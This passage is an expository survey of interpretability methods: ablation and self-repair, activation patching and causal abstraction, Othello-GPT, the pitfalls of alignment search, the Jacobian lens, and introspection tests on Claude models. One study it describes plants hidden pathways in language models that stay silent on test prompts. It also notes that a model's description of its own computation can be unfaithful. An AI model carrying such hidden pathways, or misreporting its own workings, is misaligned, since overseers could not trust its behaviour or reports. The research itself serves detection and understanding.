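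Probes predicted race with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUROC by only 0.0015. Sex was easier to predict (0.942), and removing it lowered AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict than either (0.774), but removing it caused the largest drop of any characteristic, 0.018. The size of the drop depended mainly on how strongly a characteristic was associated with the findings among the patients.

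Removing race also barely changed the gap in AUROC between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that networks treat groups unequally because they encode race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* had found demographic information in models that detect disease from X-rays and from images of eyes and skin, and had linked this encoding to fairness gaps.

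Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers after each removal, so their result shows that a classifier does not need a linear trace of race, but not that a particular detector already in use makes no use of race. Nonlinear probes could still detect race after the removal, with an AUROC of 0.91. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on five characteristics with a method that also removes some nonlinear traces, removing race or sex still had the least effect.

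### When removal changes nothing

Suppose a network outputs max(*a*, *b*), the larger of two numbers, and both equal 1. Setting *a* to 0 leaves the output at 1, and so does setting *b* to 0, but setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. Anyone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If *a* and *b* are copies of the same fact, the output depends on the fact but not on either copy alone, so a fair test has to remove both.

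Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, when it completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Each of its attention modules contains several parallel heads, and three heads contribute heavily to the output "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that removing all three reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

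Gong and colleagues prove that studying components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore measures each head's effect with and without the main heads in place, and identifies heads whose effect grows when the main heads are absent. It ranks a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

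A model may also recompute information that researchers have removed. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate. The word itself was still available, so BERT could presumably recover its part of speech.

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it even in models trained without dropout, a method that might be expected to produce self-repair because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing how much a head adds directly to the correct word's score with how much the score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers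 the score by 0.2, self-repair accounts for the remaining 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from word to word that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of it comes from rescaling rather than from backups. The model rescales the activation to a standard size before computing its final scores, so removing one part makes the others larger.

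Even the rest need not involve components that wait for a failure. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2's name task to two heads that normally push against the model's prediction. When the prediction weakens, they push less. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that self-repair works like this in general. They weakened a signal gradually and found that the contribution $E$ of a later component roughly follows a straight line:

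$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The signal's strength $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model and 0 after removal. If "own" is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 after the signal is removed. It appears to have switched on, but it followed the same rule in both cases. Of the 81 directions that the signal could reach in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. A straight line predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, though other smooth curves might too. Either way, a small loss after one removal is weak evidence that the model did not use what was removed.

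### When removal damages something else

A unit that outputs 5 for every input carries no information about the input. But if the next layer subtracts 5 before doing anything else, setting the unit to zero would change every answer. Replacing its output with its average, which is also 5, would change nothing. Researchers therefore often substitute an average, or a value from an unrelated text, instead of zero. Rushing and Nanda found that zeros can also distort the final rescaling more than either substitute does.

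Removal can also take away more than the intended property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct label back as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy returned to about its original level or higher for most properties, but it reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal must have destroyed other information that BERT needed.

An ablation that passes such checks shows that the removed information affected the output, but not what that information represented. The kind of error is a better clue to this than the number of errors. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information with the target word hidden, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal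 and 3,982 times after it. These errors suggest that BERT lost grammatical categories, but removing a direction that only marked short, common words might cause similar errors.

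## Replacing one content with another

Replacing an internal state is a stricter test of what it stands for than removing it. General damage can produce many wrong answers to the question about Dallas, but it would rarely produce the capital of the U.S. state the researchers had picked in advance.

### The Dallas experiment

To find the internal states for Texas and California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues trained a more interpretable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features in place of the neurons in its MLPs. They traced which features influenced which others on the prompt about Dallas, and labelled each feature by looking at other texts that activate it. They then sorted the important features into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They fixed these groups before measuring any effects on the real model, so they could not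 adjust them to suit the results.

The researchers first inhibited one group at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The model therefore seems to work out which state the sentence is about separately from what kind of answer to give.

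The researchers analysed the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a group of features for California. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had to activate the replacement features more strongly when those features stood for a place that is not a US state. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism the model uses for the original sentence.

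After the swap, one of the model's internal states is wrong about the prompt, and the model's answer is wrong in the corresponding way. We would expect this if the state can misrepresent the prompt.

The output "Sacramento" does not by itself show that the transplanted features represented California, because features that meant "say Sacramento" would have had the same effect. Lindsey and colleagues found a separate group of features for saying "Sacramento", which they did not transplant. A more direct test would put the California features into a sentence about the largest city in the state containing Dallas, where they should produce "Los Angeles".

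### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

The general form of this experiment is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Researchers run the network on a source input and save the activations at some location $L$. They then run it on a base input, overwrite the activations at $L$ with the saved ones, and let the forward pass finish. Geiger and colleagues compare the result with a hypothetical algorithm in which a variable $V$ takes its value from the source in the same way. If $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $b$ the base and $s$ the source, the hypothesis that $L$ plays the role of $V$ requires that

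$$N^{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A^{V \leftarrow s}(b) \quad \text{for all } b \text{ and } s$$

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone thinks it computes $(i + j) + k$, storing the first sum at a particular location. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network normally outputs 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). The first sum for the source is 9, so copying what is stored at that location from the source run into the base run should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. Other hypotheses about what the location stores predict other outputs.

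| What the location contributes | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $i + j$ | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| $i$ alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $k$ alone | 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 |
| $i + j + k$ | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

Two of the hypotheses give 9, so one pair of inputs is not enough to tell them all apart. Some pairs don't test whether the network uses the first sum. With the source (2, 1, 6), for example, that sum is 3 in both runs, so the output should stay at 6 either way.

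The hand-built network with the idle units fails this test. Swapping its first unit, which holds $i + j$, leaves the output at 6. Swapping the second unit gives 15. No choice of units gives 12, so the network does not compute $(i + j) + k$, although it gets every sum right.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a separate part of the network, and every intervention on those parts has the same result as the matching intervention on the variables. The algorithm can be far simpler than the network. The part corresponding to $i + j$ might also contain traces of $k$ that a probe could read, but if every swap gives the result the algorithm predicts, those traces don't affect the result.

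Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap agrees with the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues tested two networks on pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The networks had to decide whether the first sentence entails or contradicts the second. Geiger and colleagues hypothesized that a network does this by comparing matching phrases and combining the results step by step. A version of BERT that was right 88% of the time partially followed this structure, while an older type of network that was right 46% of the time showed no sign of it.

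### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of researchers editing a network's internal state involves Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its predictions were almost always legal moves.

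Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes worked best, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that such a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and learn the rules itself, like the decoder that looks up Dallas in an atlas.

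Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until they corresponded to a different board. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the new board. If the probe alone had worked out the board, we would not expect the edit to change the predictions in this way. The test is stricter than the Dallas one in one respect, because the whole set of legal moves has to change correctly, not just one word.

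Non-linear probes turned out to be unnecessary. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can read the board if they are trained to distinguish "mine" from "theirs" instead of "black" from "white". They could then control the network's moves by adding and subtracting directions in its activations. They also found a linear representation of which discs a move flips, and hints that the network may use several methods of choosing legal moves near the end of a game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer network.

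According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), this line of work points to a network that first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board, which makes it less likely that the original result was an accident of one network. The evidence that a network uses its board representation still comes mainly from experiments that edit it.

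### Maps that do the work themselves

The content of interest rarely has its own neurons, so researchers usually apply a function, called an alignment map, that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the standard method, trains this map so that swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

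*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs never produce the same activations and that every possible output is reachable from every layer.

The arithmetic network shows how this can happen. Since every input has its own activation, a map can turn the activation for (1, 2, 3) into one coordinate containing the first sum, 3, and others containing everything else about the input. After the swap, the first coordinate is 9. The map then turns this new combination back into an activation, which can be one for which the network outputs 12. The swap then succeeds even if the network never adds the first two numbers, because the map does the addition.

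Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm they tested first determines the order of the names and then gives the one that is not repeated. With non-linear maps, this algorithm matched language models of every size they tried, including two that had not learned the task. Interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot have learned any algorithm.

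Pimentel and colleagues raised this objection against probes, and the remedies for swaps are similar. With linear maps, interchange accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, but it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task. Testing on new material also helps. When the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, the flexible map mostly failed.

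Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. One reason to start with linear maps is that the next layer can read linear features directly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. A linear map may miss a variable held non-linearly, but that is a less serious error here than finding an algorithm in random weights.

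### Dormant pathways

Even a swap along a single direction can give the right answer for the wrong reason. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the base and the source, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the swap produces

$$\tilde{h} = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

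$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first also contains the number but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is zero for every input. Suppose the base is $x = 1$, the source is $x = 5$, and the direction is $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2},\ 0)$, which leaves out the third unit. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source, and the swap gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had changed the third unit from 1 to 5. But the output changed because the difference in the first unit switched on the second, which the network never uses.

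To test whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues looked for the direction GPT-2 small uses to represent which of the two names came first. They used DAS at two places: inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much each swap reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name was ahead on average. They then repeated each swap without the part of the direction that later weights ignore. For the residual stream, this was the part that three important attention heads ignore.

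| What was swapped | Reduction in lead (%) | Interchange accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: everything | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP: direction without the ignored part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: direction without the ignored part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, as in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues could find such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, the effect remained without such a part. They recommend looking for directions there, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position must pass through it.

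Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test would also reject the genuine direction in the toy network, (0, 0, 1). Removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that gives 1.8 instead of 5. This result depends on leaving the direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, the swap gives the full 5, but so does a swap along the misleading direction after the same treatment, because both then lie along the same line. The toy network is too simple for the test to tell the two directions apart, with or without rescaling. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs instead of one, so the test can be more informative there.

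Wu and colleagues also count an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as finding nothing, because GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues think that halving the lead is a lot for a single component when several share the work. But the lead can halve without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, it is still the more probable name. Wu and colleagues reached 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two groups largely agree about where the information is. They disagree about whether the MLP result is an illusion or a fact about how the network represents things.

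The learned directions in the table have a larger effect than swapping the whole state at the same place, even though each direction is only part of that state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. DAS usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to select such parts. In one small model reading film reviews, swapping a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. An unusually large effect is therefore poor evidence that a direction isolates the concept well. Swapping the whole state gives an effect to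 compare it with and requires no training.

### States the network never produces

In the toy network, every input produces hidden units of the form $(x, 0, x)$, so no input could have produced (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swaps often create unnatural states like this. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found that three common methods, including DAS, produced activations that differed from natural ones. They also note that some interventions by Lindsey and colleagues multiplied features by up to 15.

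An unnatural state can be harmless if its unusual features don't affect later layers. It can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made, because an intervention may be a good way to control a model and still be poor evidence of how the model normally works.

Measuring how far a swapped state lies from natural ones can fail to identify swaps that succeed through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these interventions, with AUROCs between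 0.21 and 0.46, because the states they produced tended to be closer to natural ones than those produced by the other successful interventions.

Liu and Chen did better by forcing neurons downstream of the intervention to stay within their range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test identified the false successes with an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

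In models without planted pathways, the results were mostly reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on neurons with activations outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of DAS's successes at the last token on a grammar task relied on such neurons when Liu and Chen made DAS avoid the directions that carry most of the relevant information. The low figures for the other models do not rule out pathways that consist only of unusual combinations of activations, each within its usual range.

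### When a successful swap is good evidence

A successful swap is good evidence that a state has a particular content when the researchers predicted a specific answer that damaging the network would be unlikely to produce, and when the same state has the right effect in different contexts. If they trained a map to find the state, the map should be simple, work on new material and fail on an untrained network. Swapping what the map finds should not have a larger effect than swapping the whole state, and the effect should persist when later activity stays within its normal range.

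The Dallas experiment meets some of these conditions. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups of features in advance and trained their stand-in model to reproduce the original model's workings rather than to make swaps succeed, so the worry about flexible maps is less serious. The strength of the interventions is a bigger problem. The result would be more convincing if the California features produced "Sacramento" at the strength they normally have in the Oakland sentence. The edits to Othello-GPT are stronger evidence in that they use simple linear directions and change a whole set of moves, but Othello-GPT is a small network trained on one game.

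Researchers could run the same test on a reconstruction of X's recommender by giving one user another's position on the left-right line and leaving the rest of the first user's position unchanged. If the line stands for politics, the suggested accounts should move towards the other user's side while still matching the first user's interests, such as football or cooking. If the football accounts changed as well, the line would stand for something broader than politics.

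## What a model could report but does not say

A successful swap shows that a model uses some content, but not that it could put that content into words. When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", it presumably uses the fact that the animal is a spider, which it doesn't state but could if asked. A model that breaks its lines at an even width must track how many characters the current line has, but it may hold that count in a form it cannot report. When asked which language a passage is in, a model both uses the answer and outputs it. The output alone shows the language, but not the spider or the count.

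### How the Jacobian lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues set out to find the content that a model could report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change to the residual stream at some layer and token. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream, both at that token and at later ones. For a very small change, the effect is linear, and a grid of numbers called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives how much one number in the final stream changes per unit of change in one number of the earlier stream. The lens averages many of these grids:

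$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial z_n}{\partial x_n}$$

Each of the $N$ terms is the Jacobian for one pair of tokens in one prompt. Here $x_n$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and the token where the change occurs, and $z_n$ is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. The pairs come from 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text. To read an activation $h_\ell$, the researchers compute

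$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Multiplying by $J_\ell$ replaces all the later layers. The rest is the model's usual last step. "Norm" rescales the result, the final weight matrix $W_U$ converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives the lens's ranked list.

The average matters because the effect of a direction in a single context depends on both what the direction stands for and how the model is using it there. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three contexts. In the first, which is about legs, the push also raises the score of "8" by 0.9, but in the other two it doesn't change that score. From the first context alone, the lens would label the direction "8". Averaged over all three, the increase is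 0.5 for "spider" and 0.3 for "8", so the lens labels it "spider".

An older method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output, and it tends to skip intermediate steps. On a question whose unstated step was "Mars" and whose answer was "red", it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

The lens also supplies one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation by adding up a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space, and the sum closest to an activation is its verbalizable part. This part accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations.

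To swap one concept for another, the researchers exchange the amounts of two directions:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big) \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The columns of $V$ are the two directions, $c$ is the amount of each in the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If the directions for "spider" and "ant" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 0.5, 2) would become (0.5, 3, 2). The third number stays the same because neither direction involves it. Real lens directions overlap, so the researchers use $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, to compute $c$.

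### Unstated steps in the model's reasoning

Since the lens finds directions that make a model say certain words, changing those directions should change what the model says. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and swapping its direction for the "Rugby" direction made the model name rugby. The model also reasons with these directions, which was less predictable.

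In the sentence about webs, "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6" instead of "8". They also tested 50 two-step questions, replacing the true middle step in each with a random alternative from the same category. The model's top answer fitted the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

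The same swap works across different questions, though less reliably. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to China's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts, especially number words, that were only weakly present in the lens to begin with.

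These experiments don't show that the verbalizable part matters more than the rest of the activation, because they change only that part. The researchers therefore built representations of concepts without using the lens. For the naming task, they took the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. For 90 two-step questions, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply the same middle step in different ways, and subtracted the average over all the middle steps. They then split each representation into its verbalizable part and the remainder, and swapped each separately.

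| What was swapped | Replacement among the top five answers, naming task (%) | Answer fits the replacement, two-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88 | 60 |
| Verbalizable part of the representation | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the verbalizable part held fixed | 0 | 6 |

For the two-step questions, the verbalizable part explained only about 10–15% of the variance in the representations, yet swapping it worked as well as swapping the lens directions. Swapping the remainder also had some effect, but it fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers held the verbalizable part at its original value throughout the forward pass. They conclude that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into verbalizable form. This may be right, but holding the verbalizable part fixed also keeps the original concept active, and some of the drop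 could come from the original concept outweighing its replacement.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers another explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general direction for French things with a direction for capitals, without first identifying France. Swapping out "France" would then change the answer by altering the direction for French things. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude because swapping the intermediate step takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer.

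Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia ran a replication on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and their results are less clear on this point. Their lens recovered unstated concepts in multilingual prompts and in prompts with typing errors, and swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model named. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda suspects that the two-step questions were too easy because they used pairs as closely related as France and Paris, and that the other failures may come from experimental mistakes or the model's weaker abilities. Nanda still considers the core claims replicated, but the lens evidence that a model uses an unstated middle step, rather than something close to the answer, comes mostly from Anthropic's models.

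Reportable content need not be a step towards the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" ranked first in the lens at several layers. In another test, they made the model begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" then appeared far more strongly in the lens than when they made it choose the option it preferred, yet in 88% of cases the model still went on to argue for the rejected option.

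### Information used outside the verbalizable part

To find out which tasks depend on the verbalizable part, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. While the model processed the question, they swapped the passage's language for another in the lens directions, such as "Spanish" for "French" when the passage was in Spanish.

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
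|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence interrupts the Spanish) | Yes | Yes |

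Across the eight passages, answers to direct questions and to questions requiring further reasoning almost always changed to match the swap. The continuations and the detection of a foreign sentence hardly changed. Yet the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every kind of task. So a word's appearance in the lens, like a successful probe, does not show that the model is using it for the task at hand.

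The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still continue in Spanish by drawing directly on the Spanish words of the passage. That fits the researchers' conclusion that fluent continuation doesn't need the verbalizable "Spanish", but it doesn't show how the model represents the language when it continues the text.

The line-length experiment goes further, because the count doesn't appear in the lens until a question requires it. The model read passages with line breaks at a regular width. When it continued a passage, it broke the lines at about the right place, and no numbers appeared in the lens. A swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When asked how long the line was, the model answered "46", numbers appeared in the lens at 20 tokens, and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When it was asked for the first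 letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more tokens, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The pattern held across 11 passages.

The failed swap during line-breaking is weak evidence by itself, because there was almost nothing in the lens to swap. The better evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly while the lens showed no numbers. The same lens readily showed numbers when a question required them, so it could detect a count held in a form the model could put into words.

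This makes "could the model report it?" ambiguous. While the model continues the passage, it holds the count in a form it cannot report. If asked, it converts the count into a reportable form and answers correctly. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can make the information reportable, but not that it was reportable before the question. To say that content was reportable during a particular forward pass, we need evidence from that pass.

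The researchers also removed the verbalizable part more broadly by deleting the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for any word the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge grammar and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero, and its translations and summaries became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. On a set of school mathematics problems, the removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Presumably the written steps partly replaced the verbalizable part.

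### What the lens can miss

The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and someone has to notice that they belong together. The lens also gives an unordered list of words, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to Gurnee and colleagues, who can't tell whether the cause is noise or content that the lens fails to name.

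What appears in the lens depends on which concepts have tokens. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda and colleagues found these phrases in the lens on ambiguous sentences, for example at the end of a line that looks like prose until the line break suggests a poem. Pushing the activations away from these phrases made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The results are preliminary, but if they hold up, a model with only English tokens might carry out the same step without leaving a trace in the lens.

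In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces almost nothing meaningful. These layers may contain no reportable content, or they may hold it in a form the lens cannot read. The researchers also cannot explain how content enters the verbalizable part, and they have no rule for predicting which tasks will use it. They describe tasks such as continuing a text as automatic and tasks such as naming its language as flexible, but many tasks are hard to classify in advance. A word's absence from the lens output is therefore only moderate evidence that the model could not have reported the content.

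### The comparison with conscious access

The study's main comparison is with global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. In their commentary, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close parallels. The verbalizable part has limited capacity, many components of the model read from it, and it matters more for flexible reasoning than for routine tasks. They also point to differences. For example, a transformer has no feedback loops within a forward pass, and the model has no body and no lasting memory of events.

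One of the further tests Dehaene and Naccache suggested examined what a model needs in order to leave a concept unsaid. The model read a passage that implied a country without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the lens direction for "France" from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it from earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country when asked, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different one. So the model seems to need the concept in verbalizable form in its earlier layers to avoid saying it, but can say it without that.

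Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims in their commentary. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream with shared mechanisms, and the strongest is that the stream works as global workspace theory describes. They find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive but inconclusive for the second. One of their worries is that the lens selects directions because they influence later words, which would make it less surprising that these directions influence many parts of the model, even if they had little else in common.

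Whether a model could have reported a particular fact depends only on the most modest claim, not on whether models have subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain about it.

### Whether a model's own report is evidence

Asking a model what it had in mind is easier than building a lens, but the answer may not show what the model computed earlier. Suppose a model answers "8" and then, when asked which animal it was thinking of, says "a spider". It may have reread the sentence and worked out the animal afresh, in which case its answer would be right whatever had happened in the earlier forward pass. A model can also be wrong about its own methods. As Dehaene and Naccache point out, Lindsey and colleagues found that a model's description of how it adds numbers had little to do with how it reached the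 result.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore asks for more than a correct report. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, adopt the same four criteria:

- Accuracy: the report is true of the internal state.
- Grounding: the report depends on that state and would change if the state did.
- Internality: the dependence runs through the model's activations, not through text that it has already written.
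- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, instead of just turning the state into words.

To test for this, Lindsey added the representation of a concept such as "oceans" to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The text contains no clue to the answer, so the model can't find it by rereading. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the result in open models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that the effect did not appear in that open model.

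Gurnee and colleagues had more success with lens directions. When they injected the direction for "lightning" while the model read the user's message, the model later reported lightning as the injected thought. It did not mention lightning earlier in its response, so the injection had not simply made the word more likely everywhere. Across many concepts, the model named the injected concept in most trials. Injecting the part of a concept that lies outside the verbalizable set rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength. Switching off the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best transmit lens directions cut the reporting rate from 54% to 9%.

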